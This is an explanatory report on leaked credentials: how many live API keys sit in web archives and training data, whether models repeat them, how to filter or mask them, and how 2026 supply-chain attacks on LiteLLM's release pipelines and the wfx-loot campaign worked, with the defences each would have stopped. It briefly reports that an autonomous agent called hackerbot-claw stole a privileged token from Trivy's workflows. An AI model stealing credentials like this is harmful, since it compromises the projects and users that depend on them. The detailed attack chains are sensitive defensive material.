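The best available count of working keys on the web comes from Truffle Security, which makes the secret-finding program TruffleHog. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes the company's scan of the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. That edition contained 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages.

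Twenty servers downloaded the archive's 90,000 files, split each one into pieces and ran TruffleHog on the pieces. The program tried each suspected secret at the service it belonged to, and Leon counted only those that worked. He found 11,908, spread over 2.76 million pages, or about one page in every 970.

Leon found 63% of the keys on more than one page, and one key for a service called WalkScore appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Some web developers had used the same key on many clients' sites. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears often in their training data.

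The article's title overstates what the scan found. DeepSeek's training data isn't public, so Leon scanned an archive that DeepSeek is known to use. Developers usually filter such archives before training, so nobody outside the company knows how many of these keys were in the data used to train its models. On the other hand, the scan covered only one edition of one archive, and many more strings looked like secrets but didn't pass the login test.

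### Whether models repeat the keys

A key in the training data creates a new danger only if the trained model can reproduce it. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) tested this on coding tools by removing credentials from public files and asking the tools to fill the gaps. Its results show that such tests can easily be misleading.

Security Boulevard's *Yes, GitHub’s Copilot can Leak (Real) Secrets* (2023) reports that 2,702 of 8,127 suggestions from GitHub Copilot contained a plausible secret, as did 129 of 736 from Amazon's CodeWhisperer. A secret counted as plausible if it had the right format and passed some filters, so the model could have invented it. The researchers tried only a subset of the secrets and found two that worked.

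Zhao and colleagues collected 500 valid API keys, 100 from each of five providers, and planted them in short pieces of code. They trained three open models on this code, then tried to recover the keys using only the models' answers, as an ordinary customer would have to. Because they knew which keys they had planted, they could separate recovered keys from invented ones.

The table shows how many of each provider's 100 keys they recovered, averaged over the five providers:

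| Model | By asking the model directly | With the researchers' best method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 28.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44.2 | 49.4 |

The best method recovered 65 of the 100 Google keys from LLaMA-3, but only 17 of the OpenAI keys. Most of the plausible keys were made up. In one set of tests, about 24% of the candidate Google keys were real, compared with about 2% of the candidate OpenAI keys. A thief would therefore have to try many false keys, which the provider might notice.

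These rates probably exaggerate the danger from ordinary models. The researchers trained each model on a small set of code containing keys shortly before the test, whereas a given key in a large model's training data appears among trillions of other words.

Zhao and colleagues also tested three existing models and show six keys they recovered: three from Qwen3-27B, two from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from GPT-Codex 5.3. All six matched keys in public code on GitHub, so the models had probably memorised them. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't test whether any still worked. The six keys show that such leaks can happen, but not how often, because the researchers don't give the number of attempts. A thief could have found the same keys by searching GitHub, but a model could keep repeating a key after its owner deleted the file.

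### Filtering the data or revoking the keys

A developer can remove secrets from its data before training. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, rejects any sample that appears to contain a credential. It looks for known formats, such as those of AWS keys and GitHub tokens, and for strings that seem random.

The toolkit can also look for words such as "key" and "secret", but this test is off by default because it would reject too much ordinary prose. Developers can turn it on for code. With the test off, a simple password such as `spring2026` could get through, because it has no special format and doesn't look random.

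Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, tested a method that keeps the rest of the sample. A publicly available language model reads the data and estimates how likely each token, or piece of text, is to follow the text before it. For a group of n tokens, the surprise is:

surprise = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | preceding text)

A token the model gives a 50% probability has a surprise of about 0.7, and one it gives a 1% probability has a surprise of about 4.6. Random keys are hard to predict, so they score high. When a group's score reaches a chosen threshold, the training software does not train the new model to predict the tokens in that group. Those tokens stay in the sample as context for the rest of it.

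Researchers at OpenAI planted 100 invented private values in 10,000 conversations about code, so each value appeared 100 times. They trained a model on the data, gave it roughly the first three-quarters of each value and had it generate the rest 128 times. Without masking, at least one attempt came close for 66.3% of the values. With the strongest masking, the rate fell to 2.3%, and the model did about as well on the coding tasks. For the invented account-recovery credentials, the rate fell from 74.7% to zero.

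Credentials from real code repositories were harder to find. The method's F1 score was 0.471, where 1 means that it masks every credential character and nothing else. At that score, a filter that caught 80% of credential characters would also mask about two ordinary characters for each one it caught. Two widely used rule-based scanners, Gitleaks and detect-secrets, did worse. *CuratorKIT* uses detect-secrets, so its filter probably misses many credentials too.

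The specialised tools CredSweeper and OpenAI's Privacy Filter did better on this test. However, the Privacy Filter did little to prevent recovery of the planted values in the training experiment, so a good detection score doesn't guarantee protection in another setting. Tyagi and colleagues say their own method offers no formal guarantee either, because a model might still learn a value from its context or from an unmasked copy.

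Filtering keys out of training data protects only the model trained on that data. The key is still on the web page, in the archive and in any model that has already memorised it. All of these copies become useless once the issuer revokes the key.

Suppose a web archive contains 10,000 working keys. A filter that catches 95% of them leaves 500 in the training data, but a thief can still collect all 10,000 from the archive. If the issuers revoke 4,000 instead, those stop working everywhere, but the other 6,000 still work. With both measures, about 300 working keys remain in the training data.

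A developer usually can't revoke the keys it finds in its data, because they belong to strangers. Leon faced the same problem with nearly 12,000 keys. Writing to every website owner seemed impractical, partly because many wouldn't know what a secret was and the messages might look like spam. Truffle Security instead contacted the companies whose customers had leaked the most keys, and helped them revoke or replace several thousand. An AI developer could also report the keys it finds to the companies that issued them. It may have to let those companies test whether the keys still work, because trying a stranger's key raises the ethical problem that stopped Zhao and colleagues.

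The better first step, revoking a leaked key or filtering it out of the training data, depends on where the key came from. If it is on the public web, revoking it helps far more, because thieves can find the key without the model. If a customer pasted it into a private conversation, the model may be the only way for a stranger to get it, so filtering the conversation before training matters more. The customer should still replace the key, since the developer's logs may contain it too.

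Revocation also doesn't change what the model learns about writing code. Leon points out that even dead keys and made-up examples can teach a model to put secrets directly in a program. Masking only the key may leave much of this lesson in place, because the model still learns to write the rest of the line. Rejecting the whole sample, as *CuratorKIT* does, removes the bad example along with any useful code around it.

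## Credentials in build and release pipelines

A release pipeline runs code written by strangers, often on the same machine that holds the credentials for publishing the company's software.

### Other people's code beside the company's keys

Suppose the company with the coding assistant publishes a new version every week. Its release pipeline works through these steps:

1. It starts a clean machine and copies the company's source code from the code host.
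2. It downloads the packages that the code depends on. There may be hundreds, because most packages depend on others.
3. It runs tests and a scanner that looks for known security flaws.
4. It builds the package that customers will install.
5. It uploads that package to a registry with a publishing token.

People outside the company maintain most of the code that runs in steps 2 to 4, including the scanner. A package can run commands as soon as the pipeline installs it. If the company keeps its publishing token in an environment variable for the whole pipeline, all of this code can read the token before step 5.

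An attacker who gets a few malicious lines into a popular package can run code in the pipelines of projects that use it without breaking into those projects. The pipelines download the new version automatically, sometimes many times a day, and run it in the same environment as their keys. Some of those keys can publish other packages, so the attacker can use them to repeat the attack on a new set of projects.

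### LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026

The theft that reached LiteLLM, the program for forwarding requests to AI models, began with Trivy, a scanner made by Aqua Security. In late February 2026, according to the security firm SOCRadar, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole a privileged token from Trivy's GitHub workflows, which are files that list the steps of automated jobs. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, so the intruder may have been able to read some of the replacements.

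About three weeks later, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the access that remained. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how the group published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. The group also redirected all but one of the version labels of Trivy's GitHub add-on, so projects asking for an older version got malicious code too. Boost counts 75 of 76 labels redirected, and SOCRadar counts 76 of 77.

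LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its own pipeline. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three weaknesses that made the theft possible. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, the credentials for publishing LiteLLM were fixed secrets in environment variables, and the pipeline didn't specify a particular version of Trivy, so it ran the malicious one. Trivy only needed to read source code, but it could also read the publishing credentials.

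On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the security firm Endor Labs found the malicious code in the uploaded packages but not in LiteLLM's GitHub repository, where a reviewer might have seen it. The code collected SSH keys, cloud tokens and `.env` files. In the later version, it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM.

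LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month, or roughly 2,200 a minute, so 40 minutes was long enough to affect many companies. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the security firm Hudson Rock later found an archive of 433,909 stolen files. Of these, 118,829 contained data copied from pipeline machines, which Hudson Rock tied to 2,488 business domains.

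CloudSEK estimated that the theft may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines. The pipeline figure is almost exactly the number of files in the archive, so it may count files instead, and one pipeline can produce many files. The estimates of affected organisations agree closely, but they may be based on the same archive. Finding a company's domain in a stolen file also doesn't show that anyone used its keys.

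Mercor, which recruits people to produce and check training data for AI developers, was among the companies affected. The malicious package could steal the keys to a company's cloud storage, and a data contractor's storage may hold its clients' projects as well as its own records. An AI developer that hired Mercor could therefore have been exposed even if it never installed LiteLLM or Trivy itself. Information from Mercor's breach reportedly helped outsiders find Claude Mythos. LiteLLM's accounts of the March incident cover its own pipeline rather than the thefts at each victim, so they don't establish which credentials the thieves took from Mercor.

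### Replacing stored keys with signed statements

After March, LiteLLM set out to remove the fixed publishing credentials from its pipeline. It chose a form of workload identity federation, in which a service accepts another platform's signed statement about a running job instead of a stored key.

Suppose the company with the coding assistant builds its software on GitHub and needs to copy the result to storage at Amazon:

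1. An administrator creates a role in the company's Amazon account. A role is a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. Its trust policy names the outside platform whose statements Amazon should accept, here GitHub, and describes the job that may use the role.
2. The release job starts on GitHub. Its workflow gives it permission to request a statement about itself.
3. The job requests a statement for use at Amazon. GitHub fills in the facts from its own records and signs them, so the job can't claim to be a different one.
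4. The job sends the statement to Amazon.
5. Amazon verifies GitHub's signature, checks that the statement hasn't expired, and compares its contents with the trust policy.
6. If everything matches, Amazon issues a credential for the role, typically for an hour.

A shortened statement might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com",
  "aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "sub": "repo:example-ai/assistant:environment:release"
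}
```

The role's trust policy would include this condition:

```json
{
  "StringEquals": {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:example-ai/assistant:environment:release"
  }
}
```

Here, `release` is the name of a protected environment on GitHub. The company can, for instance, allow only jobs from the main branch to use it, or require a person to approve each job first. If the policy accepted `repo:example-ai/*` instead, any job in any of the company's repositories could get the credential, even one on a newly created branch.

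Trusted publishing is the same exchange with a package registry. On PyPI, a project's owner registers the repository, the workflow filename and, optionally, the environment. When the release job presents a matching statement, PyPI returns an upload token for that project, valid for 15 minutes.

OpenNET's *В ходе атаки GhostAction скомпрометировано 817 репозиториев на GitHub* describes a September 2025 campaign in which attackers used 327 hijacked GitHub accounts to add a malicious workflow to 817 repositories and stole 3,325 secrets. One repository belonged to FastUUID, a package that LiteLLM depends on. The workflow sent FastUUID's PyPI token to an outside server, but researchers noticed before anyone had used it to publish. If FastUUID had used trusted publishing, the repository would have had no PyPI token to steal.

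But the attackers could already change FastUUID's workflows, so they could have made the one that publishes the package upload malicious code. PyPI would then have received a genuine statement from the registered repository and workflow. The statement identifies the job but doesn't show whether the person who last changed the workflow was authorized to do so.

### The October 2026 breach, link by link

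By October, LiteLLM's release process was much stronger. The article *LiteLLM* in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator lists a private release repository, trusted publishing, signed images and an approval account tied to a laptop in the office. Attackers still published a malicious version on 21 October.

LiteLLM at first suspected that its engineers' tokens had leaked through log files, and Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that explanation the next day. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), by the company's director of security and one of its engineers, then replaced it with a fuller account that begins almost five months earlier.

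On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a settings file to a public repository. It contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental tool in which coding agents propose changes to GitHub repositories. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Revoking it that day would have prevented the attack. An early enough expiry date would have too, because the attacker didn't use the key until 136 days later.

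On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the internet address the attacker used. If the platform had accepted the key only from the company's own network, a copy found in a public repository would not have been enough to get in.

The attacker extracted a GitHub token from the platform. The token came from GitHub's command-line program and belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so it gave access to every repository, although the agents only needed to propose changes. A one-hour installation token for selected repositories would have limited the attacker to those, and a credential broker could have kept even that token unreadable. GitHub normally makes people confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but Jensen and Wang explain that it doesn't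 require this for command-line tokens.

Between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC that evening, the attacker created temporary branches in two repositories and ran workflows that sent the pipelines' secrets to an outside address. These secrets included similar tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker also got into other internal systems and searched them mainly for keys to AI models.

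Pipelines should not have had access to engineers' personal tokens. Restricting secrets to jobs on protected branches would have helped if the attacker had stolen an ordinary account, but anyone with an owner's token can change that restriction. The attacker deleted the records of both runs within minutes. An alert for deleted runs, sent to a system outside GitHub, could have given LiteLLM more than ten days to respond.

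On 21 October, the attacker tried to change the release repository through an ordinary proposal but couldn't get the required approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the repository's protection and push the change directly. The change made the pipeline take its source code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a copy the attacker controlled, instead of `BerriAI/litellm`.

Protection that no single token could turn off would have stopped this attack. An automatic check of the source might also have stopped it. Help Net Security reports that the build records for LiteLLM's container image listed the lookalike repository. A system outside the attacker's control could have compared that name with the real repository's before publication and refused the release.

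The attacker then started the release from one engineer's account and approved it from the other's. The remaining events took less than three hours:

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | The malicious version appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious container images appear in two registries |
| 11:53 | The attacker begins deleting the pipeline's run records |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security firm Upwind reports the attack |
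| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the images or pointing their labels at clean ones |

The images stayed up longer partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Letting the staff on duty withdraw releases, but not publish them, would have shortened the delay without helping an attacker publish.

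The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. Automated builds inflate that figure, so it isn't a count of victims. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could access. A credential valid for one hour and copied at 11:39 would have expired by then.

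### When one person gives both approvals

LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule so that it could publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release between them.

GitHub received a valid request from each engineer's account and had no way to know that one person had sent both. Two-person approval protects a release only if taking over the second account is a separate piece of work for the attacker. Suppose each engineer's token has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that both happen is:

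0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If both tokens are in the same pipeline, a thief with a 1% chance of getting into it has a 1% chance of stealing both. The second approval then adds almost no protection against theft, although it may still catch an honest mistake.

The device-locked account would have required something the attacker couldn't copy from a server, but Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token could have been used to relax or remove this requirement. They believe the attacker used the engineers' tokens because changing the rule would have left more noticeable entries in the audit log. Restoring the old rule is therefore not enough unless changing it also requires something a thief can't copy.

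Developers can approve each release with a physical security key, which never reveals its private key and can require a touch before each signature. The signature should cover a hash of the package and the name of the source repository, so that an approval for one build can't be used for another. The registry, or another system that the GitHub owner can't reconfigure, should check the signature before accepting the release.

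Even with hardware approval, a tired engineer could miss the extra hyphen in `Berri-AI` and approve the wrong thing, so software should check the name against a fixed list before asking the engineer to touch the device. Hardware approval may also delay a fix until someone reaches the office. LiteLLM could have registered a second device for its busy week, which would have allowed more releases without letting stolen tokens alone authorize them.

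Signing a release doesn't replace this approval. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature correctly identified the pipeline, which by then was running the attacker's instructions. Since 15 November, LiteLLM has used keyless signing, in which the release job proves its identity and gets a short-lived signing certificate. This leaves no permanent signing key to steal, but someone who controls the release job can still obtain a signature.

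### The wfx-loot campaign

On 10 November 2026, an attacker greatly increased their use of stolen GitHub credentials to take secrets from other people's pipelines. The security firm Aikido named the campaign wfx-loot, after labels in the attacker's code. In its analysis, Aikido doesn't explain how the attacker got the credentials.

The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) describes how an attacker opened harmless-looking pull requests to test whether hijacked accounts could change repositories. In some repositories, the attacker then added a program that collected the secrets available to the project's workflows. The attacker usually reverted the change within minutes and deleted the logs, so a gap in the numbering of a project's workflow runs may be the best remaining sign of the attack.

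Published counts of the affected repositories differ because they measure different stages:

| Repositories | What the figure counts | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 61,764 | Received a test pull request | Aikido |
| 8,093 | Received malicious commits on the default branch by early 12 November | SafeDep, another security firm |
| At least 1,806 | Ran the stealer | Aikido |

Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* reports that the attacker pushed the stealer into tens of thousands of repositories. The published counts support that number for the tests but not for the stealer. SafeDep's figure is a minimum because SafeDep searched only default branches, and the attacker also used temporary ones. None of the counts includes private repositories. Dividing 1,806 by 8,093 wouldn't give a reliable success rate, since the two firms searched in different ways.

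About one in six of the tested repositories, 10,431 in all, didn't belong to the hijacked account. The attacker reached them because their owners had added the account's user as a collaborator or organisation member. A company's pipeline secrets can therefore be stolen through a volunteer's token, even if none of its employees' credentials are compromised.

Some projects accepted a change only after it passed automatic tests. The stealer could get around this rule by forging passing results. Such a rule gives little protection when a stolen token can both change the code and report that the tests passed.

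### Why a changed trust policy outlasts new secrets

The wfx-loot program also used the cloud credentials it found. It created long-lived Amazon keys, and it changed the rules that determine who can get new credentials. Suppose it ran in the assistant company's pipeline, in a job whose cloud role was allowed to manage access:

1. The program uses the job's credential to rewrite the role's trust policy. The policy had accepted only the company's release job, and now it accepts any Amazon account.
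2. The company discovers the theft. It revokes the job's credential and replaces every password, key and token.
3. The attacker opens an ordinary Amazon account and requests a credential for the company's role.
4. Amazon checks the altered trust policy, finds that it permits the request, and issues a new credential.

Replacing secrets doesn't help in step 4 because the attacker no longer relies on anything stolen from the company. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the program added a trust policy that accepts signed statements from workflows in the compromised repository. Help Net Security reports that those workflows can then sign in to Azure even after the owner has replaced every token.

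The company has to compare each trust policy with a known good copy and remove anything it didn't add. It also has to look for new keys, as it would after the theft of any credential that can create others. It could have prevented the change in step 1 by giving the release job permission to upload files but not to edit roles or trust policies.

Incomplete cleanup may already have helped the attacker. An October campaign known as GhostAction had added malicious workflows to many repositories. In more than 100 of them, the wfx-loot attacker put the new stealer into GhostAction's workflow files, which the owners evidently had not deleted. Aikido thinks different people probably ran the two campaigns.

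### What each defence would have stopped

Pinning a dependency means telling the pipeline to use one exact version and check its hash. If LiteLLM's pipeline had pinned the Trivy scanner this way, it would have rejected the altered version in March. Specifying a version label would not have been enough, because TeamPCP moved the labels to the altered code. LiteLLM's own container image was not affected by the attack because its build used pinned packages, according to the company's notice at the time, *Security Update*.

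Many of LiteLLM's users seem to have had similar protection in October. The security firm Socket puts the package's downloads at about 23 million a week. At an even rate, that would be about 237,000 in the 104 minutes before PyPI acted. Wiz's estimate of 49,000 malicious downloads is about a fifth of that, so most pipelines may have been requesting older versions. The comparison is rough because download rates vary by time of day and the figures come from different sources.

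Pinned packages go out of date, so the company has to update them deliberately. Dholakia and Jaff planned a waiting period before LiteLLM adopts a new version of a package. PyPI blocked both malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and the one in October within two hours, so a one-day wait would have avoided all three. But the wait would also delay urgent security fixes by a day unless someone made an exception, and an attacker could write code that stays inactive until it ends.

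Separating the build from the publication protects the publishing credential. LiteLLM decided after March to run its tests, security scans and publication in isolated environments. In outline, such a workflow might look like this:

```yaml
jobs:
  build:
    permissions:
      contents: read
    # install packages, run tests, build the release
  publish:
    needs: build
    environment: release
    permissions:
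      id-token: write
    # check the finished package and upload it
```

Only the `publish` job can request the signed statement, and it runs almost no outside code. If one job did both the building and the publishing, a malicious package could request the statement, even with trusted publishing. A malicious tool in the `build` job can still alter the finished package before the `publish` job uploads it. A company can reduce this risk by building the same source on two separately maintained systems and comparing the results.

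| Defence | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | wfx-loot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project pins outside code by hash | Would have rejected the altered Trivy | No effect, because the attacker changed the pipeline itself | Little effect, for the same reason |
| Users pin LiteLLM | Would have protected them from the malicious versions | Would have protected them from the malicious version | Not relevant |
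| Separate build and publish jobs | Would have kept the publishing credentials from Trivy | No effect, because the attacker controlled both jobs | Limits what one altered job can take |
| Hardware-bound approval | Would have helped only if PyPI had required it, because the thieves bypassed the pipeline | Would have blocked the release unless the owner's token removed the rule | Can block a release, but not the theft of secrets from other jobs |
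| Narrow trust policies | No effect on stored publishing keys | No effect, because the real release job made the request | Limit which cloud roles an altered workflow can use |

A small company can start by pinning its dependencies and separating its jobs, which mostly means editing files it already has. Neither step would have stopped the October attacker, who held an owner's token. To guard against that kind of theft, the company needs to keep owners' tokens out of its automated systems and require a physical device for changes to the release rules.
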